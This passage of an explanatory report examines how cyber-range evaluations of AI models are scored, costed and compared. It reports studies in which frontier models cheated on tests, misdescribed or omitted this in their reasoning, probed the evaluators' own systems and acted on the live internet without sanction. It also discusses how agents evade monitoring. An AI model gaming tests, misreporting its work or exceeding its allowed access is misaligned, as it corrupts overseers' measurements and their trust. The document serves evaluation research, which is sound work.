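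The measure assumes that failure has no consequence beyond the money spent, so it is less useful for assessing an attacker who has one target and can't risk being noticed. When no run succeeds, the measure gives no figure. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent in that case, since a failure after spending $10,000 is much more informative than a failure after spending $2.

### Would a human expert be cheaper?

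Soon after AISI published its first Mythos Preview result in April 2026, Bowley argued in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the same job for less. He started from an Opus 4.6 run that used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and completed 22 steps. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and he expected the later steps to need more tokens, so he estimated $880 per run. Three in ten runs completed the attack, so he put the cost of each completed attack at $2,900 to $3,500. He assumed a human would need 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, or $1,750 to $2,625.

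The $880 figure is probably too high. It is 11 times the cost of the Opus run, but the price per token is only five times as high. Mythos Preview would therefore have had to use 2.2 times as many tokens as the Opus run, which had already used the 100 million AISI allowed either model. Multiplying AISI's later figure of $85 by five gives an estimate of $425. The actual cost could have been higher if Mythos Preview wrote more text than Opus, since output costs more than input, or lower because successful runs can stop early.

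*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of $12,500 per attempt. Crosley explains that this charges all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million, but most of an agent's tokens are input that it rereads. Even at Opus 4.6's ordinary input price of $5 per million, 100 million tokens would cost $500, so AISI's figure of $85 suggests that most of them were charged at a discount for repeated text.

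The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. The last three rows are estimates from list prices, because AISI hasn't published the cost of a run that completed the range.

| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Completion rate | Cost per completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breunig's price, first Mythos Preview result | $12,500 | 30% | $41,667 |
| Bowley's price, first Mythos Preview result | $880 | 30% | $2,933 |
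| Five times AISI's Opus price, first result | $425 | 30% | $1,417 |
| The same price, newer checkpoint | $425 | 60% | $708 |
| Mythos 5 list price, if it also finishes 60% of runs | $170 | 60% | $283 |

Bowley's figure of 14 hours for the human is also lower than AISI's estimate of 20 hours. At his hourly rates, 20 hours would cost $2,500 to $3,800, and even the $2,933 he gives for the model is within that range.

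The April result came from only ten runs, too few to settle the question. The interval for the first checkpoint's completion rate was 7% to 65%, so at $425 per attempt, a completed attack could have cost from about $650 to $6,100. For the newer checkpoint, with an interval of 26% to 88%, the cost would be roughly $480 to $1,630. All of these costs are below that of Bowley's cheapest human, so his claim no longer holds for this cyber range unless the price per attempt is well above $425.

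Both sides of the comparison leave out some costs. Bowley assumes the expert always finishes, and the token price doesn't include building the scaffold or paying someone to supervise it. By Bowley's account, the Opus run took about 10 hours, so three or four runs in sequence would take longer than the human, but an attacker with several targets could run them all at once.

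## Can a model earn steps by a route the designers did not intend?

Yes, because most checks test whether a step's result exists, not how the agent produced it. Take a range in which step 12 is to log in to a file server with a password that the designers left on a staff computer. An agent could log in without ever finding that password on the staff computer:

- It discovers that an administrator's old password also works on the server.
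- The evaluators forgot to reset the range, and the server is still logged in from the previous run.
- Someone has posted a solution to the range online, and the agent finds the password there.
- It breaks into the computer that runs the simulation, which the rules forbid, and gets the password from it.

A check that tests only for a successful login would give credit in all four cases, but they support very different conclusions about the agent.

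### Which routes should count?

Using the old password is a valid alternative attack, so the login should count. Real networks have weaknesses like this, and a real attacker would use them. Using one may be better evidence of skill than following the planned route, because nobody planted it for an agent to find. AISI was impressed for this reason when two models solved Zero Energy by "identifying attack paths that we did not intentionally place", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If the planned path has a separate step for searching the staff computer, evaluators should mark that step as bypassed, not failed.

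Steps earned through the forgotten login shouldn't count, because the login is a fault in the range and using it shows almost nothing about what the agent could do elsewhere. Faults can be hard to tell from valid alternative routes, since real administrators make mistakes too. It helps to ask whether the same mistake could occur in the kind of network the range imitates. A careless password could, but a login left over from an earlier test run could not. Evaluators can sometimes keep an affected result if they disclose the fault. According to Help Net Security, AISI did this when a router error gave models a better start on Zero Energy than AISI had intended.

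A step completed with a password from a published solution shouldn't count, because that password is useless against any other network. But an agent that looks up flaws in common software is behaving realistically, since attackers do the same. CAISI treats information as off limits if it goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the real situation.

The same distinction applies to answers a model remembers from training. A step should count if the model remembers a flaw in widely used software, since it could exploit that flaw in a real company, but not if it remembers the password to this particular range. Memory is harder to detect than a web search because it leaves no record of where the answer came from. One warning sign is when an agent enters the right password without having found it anywhere.

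The attack on the simulation computer breaks the rules and shouldn't count, even if it was harder than the planned attack. It shows hacking skill, and evaluators should report it as a separate and possibly more worrying finding. But a real company's file server has no evaluator's computer behind it, so the attack is weak evidence of whether the agent could have crossed the network.

After a login that doesn't count, the agent may still complete later steps by itself. It did complete those steps, but it relied on access it hadn't earned. Evaluators can treat them like steps completed with human help and report them separately from the unaided score.

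### How often do models try to cheat?

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models break the rules of its cyber tests. The study defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

AISI examined 475 runs for each of five models, and all five attempted to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

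With 475 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview. The gap between those two is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks how developers train a model has a large effect.

These rates are for CTF tasks, and the rate on ranges could be higher or lower. An agent on a range usually works for much longer and has more opportunities to cheat, but a private range has no published solution to look for. The figures also count all attempts to cheat, including those that gain no credit, such as a search that finds no solution. GPT-5.4's 14.1% therefore doesn't mean that 14.1% of its successes were false.

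AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and flag the attempts. It tested this monitor on examples people had already identified, but the monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

Asking the models was much less reliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called a prohibited action acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning, wrote none about the action in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

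AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. This is reassuring for its range scores, although reviewers can only rule out cheating they can recognise.

### What CAISI found in its transcripts

In 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, using a wider definition. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman count as cheating any case in which a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The model doesn't have to break a rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent matters rather than the model's, because a score can be wrong even if the model could not have known that its solution was unwelcome.

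An agent that uses the forgotten login has cheated under this definition, but it may not have under AISI's, since the server was in scope and no rule barred the agent from using an open session. AISI also counts failed attempts, while CAISI's main figures count only successes, so their rates can't be compared.

CAISI found that models solved Cybench tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs. GPT-5 used an online answer three times, and OpenAI's older model o3 did so once. CAISI also found that agents came across a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

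The rate was higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a specified flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. Several models caused the effect without using the flaw. Many of these cases came from the same few tasks, where different models found the same loophole. On a range, one such loophole could raise the scores of several models.

Failed attempts were far more common. For example, every model in CAISI's Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none guessed correctly.

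A more recent study found a much higher rate of successful cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 Cybench tasks, with web search and no instruction against cheating. The models passed 41.5% of attempts, including 26.1% with no sign of cheating and about 15% with signs of it. That 15% is about 50 times CAISI's rate. The models were newer and had dedicated search tools, and the researchers counted a search for the challenge by name as cheating even if they couldn't confirm that the model had found the answer.

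A model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the task without one. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks in this test, but only two cleanly, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. It can probably solve more than two without shortcuts, though. When the researchers told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not look for solutions, GPT-5.4 solved nine cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues warn that differences of four tasks or fewer may be due to chance, but both increases are larger.

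### How shortcuts and broken steps change the average

On a range, a shortcut also lets the agent attempt everything that comes after. Let R be the probability that an agent reaches a certain step, p the probability that it then passes the step legitimately, and L the average number of further steps it completes once it is past. If it finds a shortcut in a share s of the runs that would otherwise have ended there, and the shortcut leaves it in the same position as the planned attack, the average rises by

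R × (1 − p) × s × (1 + L).

With R = 0.8, p = 0.5, s = 0.25 and L = 10, the increase is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 11 = 1.1 steps. The agent used the shortcut in only one run in ten, and 1.0 of the 1.1 extra steps come from later in the path. A reviewer who checked only those later steps would find nothing wrong.

A broken step has the opposite effect. If a fault makes the step impossible in every run, the average falls by

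R × p × (1 + L),

which is 4.4 steps with the same numbers. As with a step too hard for any run to pass, the evaluators also learn nothing about the steps after it.

Problems outside the network can also lower a model's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which missing tools, conflicting instructions or faulty grading made agents look worse than they were. In one case, a scoring bug in a set of METR tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also refuse to continue, which an ordinary scoring system records as a failure. If it refuses at step 5 of a 32-step range, the next 27 steps go untested, just as they would if a server had broken.

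Broken steps can also lead models to cheat. During one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried persistently to get around it, attempting to reach AISI's own evaluation systems and setting off a security alert. If this happened at step 12 of a range, a model that followed the rules would stop at step 11, while one that broke them might get through and complete ten more steps. The rule-breaking model would then score higher, even if the other was better at hacking. AISI is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

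### Closing the internet and keeping ranges private

Cutting off internet access prevents an agent from finding answers online and can greatly lower its score. *CTFusion* (2026) compared two versions of an agent on a public CTF benchmark. The version with web access solved 24.1% of the tasks, while the version without it solved 12.6%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, most of which involved copying a flag from an outside source. Legitimate online research may also explain some of the difference.

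Cutting off internet access also blocks legitimate research. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly used the internet to install software, and on cyber tasks they also read documentation. Real attackers can do both, so a fully offline score may be too low. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline but to let agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites.

Safety is another reason to restrict access. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs on two AISI ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran all its later Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

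An offline agent can still reproduce a published answer from its training data, and only a private range protects against that. Outsiders can't check results from a private range, as with Irregular's private scenarios, but evaluators can let another institute run it, as AISI and CAISI did when they tested Kimi K3 together. A private range can still contain faults, and fewer people will have had the chance to notice them.

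### Stating the rules and reading the transcripts

An instruction not to cheat is easy to add, and it reduced cheating in tests by Kouremetis and colleagues. Models attempted to cheat in 33% of runs without an instruction, 18.6% with a polite one, and 8.5% with one that threatened automatic failure. They also solved more tasks without cheating when given either instruction. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and several that had only searched the web before began looking for answers in the test system itself.

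Rules that are too broad can also distort scores, because a model that follows them strictly can score lower than one that ignores them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example from CAISI's own prompts, which had banned looking up any additional information about a flaw. CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code, as human researchers do, so it rewrote the rule to allow this.

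Evaluators also have to check whether the agents followed the rules. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives several language models each transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating, and the intended solution. The models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and people check the cases of successful cheating. The models were more reliable when they had the intended solution. On a range, however, a model that looks for departures from that solution will also flag valid alternative attacks, so a security expert has to decide which ones to accept.

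Long runs are harder to review. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their automated judge did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. A range run can include a thousand actions, so evaluators would probably need to review it in sections. That takes longer and makes it easier to miss a shortcut whose benefit appears much later.

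If the transcript leaves doubt about how the agent earned a step, evaluators can replay its route on a fresh copy of the range. A route that no longer works may have depended on something left over from an earlier run. If evaluators suspect a particular fault in the range, they can fix it and replay the route to see whether it fails at that point. Replays take experts' time, and the results aren't always clear, because some attacks depend on timing or on passwords that change with every run. A replay also can't show whether the model had memorised the answer.

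### Reporting disputed runs

When evaluators find that a model took a shortcut, CAISI suggests discarding the run if such runs are rare, or marking it as a failure if they are common. On a range, evaluators can also count only the steps completed before the shortcut.

In a hypothetical set of ten runs on a 32-step range, the agent follows the rules in eight. It completes 144 steps in total across those eight runs and finishes the attack in two of them. In the other two runs, it gets stuck after step 12, breaks a rule and then completes the remaining steps.

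| Treatment of the two disputed runs | Average steps | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all their steps | 20.8 | 4 of 10 |
| Discard them | 18.0 | 2 of 8 |
| Stop counting after step 12 | 16.8 | 2 of 10 |

Discarding the runs can inflate the model's average. Agents may be most likely to take shortcuts when they are stuck, so removing those runs also removes some of the model's worst legitimate results. Stopping the count biases the average downward, because the agent might have found a permitted way past step 12 if it had kept trying. Without the shortcuts, the model would have averaged between 16.8 and 20.8 steps.

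Evaluators should publish both scores and say where each disputed shortcut occurred. This takes little extra work once they have reviewed the transcripts, and it lets readers who disagree about whether a route was valid choose the score that fits their judgment.

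## What does the score leave out about real attacks?

Even an agent that completes every step legitimately works under conditions that real attackers rarely get. AISI acknowledged this when it published its first result for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use. Agents were not penalized for actions that would normally set off alerts. They also had network access from the start, and the designers had ensured that there was a route to the objective.

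All of this makes the steps easier than they would be in a well-defended company. But the tests also leave out things that would help an attacker, such as a human steering the agent, so a score can either overstate or understate the risk.

### How each omission changes a completed step

In a range without defenders, nobody undoes the steps an agent has completed. A stolen password works until the run ends, so the agent can return to it after hours of failed attempts elsewhere. In a defended network, somebody may notice the intrusion, change the password and disconnect the host, undoing several steps at once.

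Suppose defenders have a 5% chance at each step of discovering the agent and permanently locking it out. An agent that never fails a step would then finish only 19% of its attacks, the same as an agent with a 5% chance of failing each step when there are no defenders. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs without defenders would finish about 6% with them, if the chance of discovery doesn't depend on how well the attack is going.

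The missing tools matter because some of them act without waiting for a person. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer, watches for suspicious behaviour and can block it. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) protected a lab of eight hosts with a Microsoft EDR product and attacked the lab with NodeZero, an automated attack tool sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials, the Microsoft product suspended accounts, isolated hosts and stopped NodeZero's actions, and several tests in a row produced almost no results.

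Alerts left over from earlier tests had made the product more sensitive, so a first attack on a fresh network might have got further. Evaluators who add commercial defences to a range have to clear the alerts between runs, or later runs will be harder than earlier ones. These products also vary in quality. Prinos and Brush cite a study of eleven of them in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks.

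If there is no penalty for setting off alarms, an agent can contact every host on the network and try thousands of passwords. This is efficient when nobody is watching, but completing a step this way doesn't show that the agent could do it unnoticed.

How much an agent's noise matters depends on how well the target is monitored. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes running AI agents against a test copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

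The agent is given access at the start, so its score applies only to attacks where somebody has already broken in. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, and the agent then completes the attack 30% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 6% of the time. The chance of getting in varies so much between companies that no single correction to the score would work for all of them.

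Readers can more easily overlook that a range always has a route through it. Persistence can always succeed there, because some unexplored host or file leads to the next step. A real attacker may spend the same effort on a network with no weakness it can use.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark without this guarantee. Its targets are real phones, databases and networks with their usual defences, and Irregular plants no weaknesses and gives no hints about where to look. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. The two tests differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to planted routes alone.

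### Stealth needs its own score

An agent can be very good at moving through networks but mediocre at avoiding detection. Irregular found this pattern in September 2026 when it tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 short tasks in three fields, alongside its longer scenarios and FrontierCyber. One field is evasion, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines as avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The table combines the average success rates from the two assessments.

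| Field | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored one percentage point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol's result had changed by five points between the two assessments, so a one-point lead is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better at evasion. All three models evaded detection about half the time, while the newest had a perfect average in the other two fields.

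GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two fields, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once in its first assessment, but with so few tasks this is weak evidence that the newer model is worse at evasion.

An attack that had to pass five independent tests of this difficulty would stay hidden only about 4% of the time, so the 52% is also not the chance that a whole attack goes unnoticed. An attacker who has nearly finished, though, may not care about being noticed.

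Evaluators could measure stealth on an existing range by adding monitoring that records alerts, then reporting how many steps the agent completed before the first one. An agent that completes 22 steps but triggers its first alert during step 4 has completed only three before any alert. The total step count would stay comparable with older results as long as the monitoring didn't block the agent.

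Even this number would depend on how sensitive the monitoring was and whether anyone would have read the alert. An alert in step 4 might have ended the attack or gone unread until the following week. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from real attacks.

### Hardened targets

Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets. On FrontierCyber, the model solved 63% of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none of the "Elite" challenges, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that there were only seven. The higher rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the predictions are only a rough guide to how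 difficult a challenge is for a model.

The set-up also made some of the successes easier. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such code. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result. Socket reports that the model developed a working attack on a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system, in less than 12 hours. This result is consistent with Irregular's, because a target can have one hardened component without being fully hardened, but it shows how much such findings depend on what evaluators mean by "hardened".

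One way for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Even a model that finished The Last Ones every time would not have shown that it could do this.

Irregular carried out the assessment with OpenAI. A developer that wants to release the model benefits from a finding that it fails against fully hardened targets, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the test.

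### RAND's case for adding defenders

AISI knew about the missing defences by 2025. In a talk that year, Ghanem criticised CTF tasks for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. AISI later added defences in Zero Energy.

Two studies by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, show why tests without defences are no longer enough. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots, attempted three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the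 study's estimates were not statistically significant.

The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers' prompts to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process froze.

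The models were newer and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The targets were still passive. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

One agent in the second study saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. This is a flaw in an evaluation, like the login left open from an earlier run, but it would be a real danger to a company that hadn't fully cleaned up after an intrusion.

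### Experiments with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, tested AI attackers against AI defenders on two professional training ranges. One range was modelled on a company and the other on two organisations in a military intelligence exercise. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network first with no defender, then against a defender that had a 30-minute head start. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics.

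| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Hosts taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None | About 48 h in several sessions | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker and nearly halved the number of hosts it took over, while alias2-mini made almost no difference. On the military network, the defended attacks were much shorter than the 48 hours the undefended attacker needed, so both defenders' apparent complete victories are less conclusive. A fairer comparison is with the undefended attacker's first session, in which it took over three hosts in 4 hours 10 minutes. The researchers also say that alias2-mini put some of its firewall rules on its own machine by mistake,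 and that most of the protection came from the network's existing defenses.

The same paper shows how a defender can win by making a network useless. On a simulated network of 30 hosts, the attacker captured 20 flags with no defender and none when defenders controlled every host. The defenders had cut off so many connections that no server could be reached. A real company couldn't operate that way for long, so evaluations with defenders should also measure whether the simulated staff can still work.

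Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 more experiments on the company and military networks. In each, they told Opus 4.6 to imitate one of five known hacking groups, and they ran each imitation once against each of the two defenders on each network. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the sessions lasted about six hours.

The researchers count all ten attacks on the company network as successful, whether the attackers took over 2 hosts or 12. The attackers averaged 4.6 hosts against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. All ten attacks on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

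The fastest detection came after eight minutes, and the defender still lost all 12 hosts. Changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack helped much more than detecting it quickly. In eight of the ten company experiments, the attacker took over the defender's management software and used it to control other machines, so adding a defensive tool to a range can also give the attacker another route.

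Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout decided every outcome. That is a strong claim to base on two networks that differ in many other ways, including their passwords. The 20 experiments included no undefended runs for comparison, and the earlier paper suggests that six hours would have been too short to conquer the military network anyway.

The neat split between the networks depends partly on how the researchers classified close cases. They count an attack as successful if the agent gains control of the whole domain or takes over at least three hosts by moving through the network. But one of the ten successes on the company network took over only two hosts, at the edge of the network. An attack on the military network also took over two hosts, but it counts as a defence because the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

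Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both alias2-mini and the agent software, and another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks, but the paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes the company's technology by claiming that its automated defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The claim leaves out the company-network run in which alias2-mini lost 11 hosts, as many as the attacker took with no defender.

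Adding a defence in these experiments changed the result completely or hardly at all, depending on the network and the defender, so they don't give readers a standard amount to subtract from a score measured without defences.

### What can make a score too low

Evaluators usually don't help an agent when it gets stuck, but a real attacker can. The agent in the earlier example gets past step 19 only 30% of the time and never fails anywhere else. If a person can handle step 19, the two together will finish every time. The help may not require much skill, as when RAND's researchers dealt with frozen processes.

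Attackers already work with AI models. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* analyses a campaign in which attackers turned Claude Code into a semi-autonomous hacking agent that needed little human direction. In a 2025 forecast, the NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled attackers to stay involved until then. Models have since completed long simulated attacks unaided, but a human working with a model may still be a more realistic threat than a model alone.

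Human steering doesn't always change the result. In AISI's test of its own platform, a security researcher working with a model found the same serious flaw as the autonomous agents. Exploiting it took five linked steps, and one model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens.

Better scaffolds can also raise a score, as Wei and colleagues showed on short tasks. To allow for this, Irregular reports each model's FrontierCyber result with the scaffold that worked best. But more elaborate scaffolds don't always help. On one commercial training range, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues verified 14 of 27 flags for a single Opus 4.6 agent and the same number for a group of agents working in parallel.

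An attacker with many possible targets can also tolerate a low success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who targets 500 similar companies can expect five successes. The actual number could vary widely, because a defensive product that stops the agent at one company may stop it at every other company that uses the same product.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that a shortage of skilled attackers protects many organisations. A software company with 50 staff may escape expert attack because experts have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. Cheap agents could remove that protection even if they only make steady progress on the steps that used to require an expert.

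Many attackers don't need to complete every step. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each step of a 32-step attack, and the customer records an attacker wants are available after step 12. The agent would get the records in 54% of attempts but complete all 32 steps in only 19%. Evaluators could report how often agents reach each milestone where an attacker could already do serious harm.

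### What a high or a low score supports

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided somebody had already gained access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A high score on an undefended range can't support a much stronger conclusion.

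A high score also doesn't mean that any customer could carry out the attack. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the protections in OpenAI's released product. In RAND's first study, half the participants with AI access had at least one request refused. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests that measure only attacks leave out how AI helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before an attack.

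A low score is good evidence that the agent, working alone with the same software and token budget, would also fail on a similar network with competent defenders. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker would fail if they could help the agent when it got stuck. To judge that case, evaluators need to know which step stopped the agent and whether a person with ordinary technical skills could have completed it.

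The missing defences matter less for some organisations than for others. A bank with a full-time security team differs greatly from The Last Ones, so even a perfect score on that range is weak evidence that a model could rob the bank. A small firm with old software and nobody reading its alerts is much closer to what AISI tested.

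## Can scores be compared from one model generation to the next?

Readers can fairly compare two models' scores if both models attacked the same range with the same token budget and similar agent software, and if each made enough runs to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. Models from different generations rarely meet all of these conditions, because evaluators test them months apart and change their methods between tests.

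### The published results on The Last Ones

The table lists results published between April and July 2026. The first two are from AISI's post on Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5's first result is from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The May results are from AISI's post on the pace of progress. The July results are from CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 and from AISI's study of open-weight models. Blank cells mark unknown figures.

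| Published | Model | Runs | Token budget | Average steps | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 100M | 16 | 0 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 10 | 100M | 22 | 3 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 10 | | | 2 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | 100M | | 6 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100M | | 3 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 10 | 100M | 11 | |
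| July | Kimi K3 | 10 | 100M | 17 | 1 |
| July | Leading US models | | | 28.5 | |

CAISI doesn't name the US models in the last row. It says separately that four publicly released closed models had finished the range, and that the two most capable did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. If 28.5 is the average for those two models, their 13 finished runs account for 416 of the 570 steps completed, and their seven unfinished runs averaged 22 steps. That would match the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's average across all its runs, including the three it finished.

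AISI doesn't explain in its May post why GPT-5.5 went from two finished runs to three, or mention the earlier figure. It may have made ten new runs or tested a different version of the model. The Decoder calls the model on AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", while AISI's text calls it GPT-5.5. Either way, the change is only one run. If an unchanged model finishes a quarter of its runs, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least one finish about 80% of the time.

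Using an older figure can reverse a ranking. In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level CTF tasks as 73%. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, it put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. Comparing Mythos Preview's earlier score with GPT-5.5's would put Mythos Preview ahead, but GPT-5.5 leads in the second set of results. Both gaps are small, and the two models are also close on The Last Ones if GPT-5.5 is compared with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that people have cited GPT-5.5's parity with Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks to question how dangerous Mythos is.

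### Which points on the April chart are comparable?

AISI's April chart shows nine models from several generations, but AISI didn't run them all for equally long or equally often.

| Models | Runs up to 10M tokens | Runs up to 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

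The oldest and newest models are best compared at 10 million tokens, where all nine models have at least ten runs. This comparison is fair, but it leaves out much of the progress because the newest models have the least opportunity to show what they can do at that point. No model in AISI's tests has finished the range with so few tokens.

At 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are directly comparable, with ten runs each. Four other models have only five runs each. If their scores vary as much from run to run as those of the first three, the 95% confidence interval for a five-run average is about 1.7 times as wide as for a ten-run average. A lead of two or three steps over one of the five-run models could easily be due to chance.

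Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o have no result at 100 million tokens. Suppose an old model averages 4 steps at 10 million tokens, and a new one averages 10 steps at 10 million and 22 at 100 million. At the same budget, the new model leads by 6 steps. Comparing each model's result at its largest budget gives a lead of 18 steps, but 12 of those come from giving the new model ten times as many tokens. More tokens might not have helped the oldest models much, since The Decoder describes GPT-4o's curve as flattening early, but AISI didn't test this.

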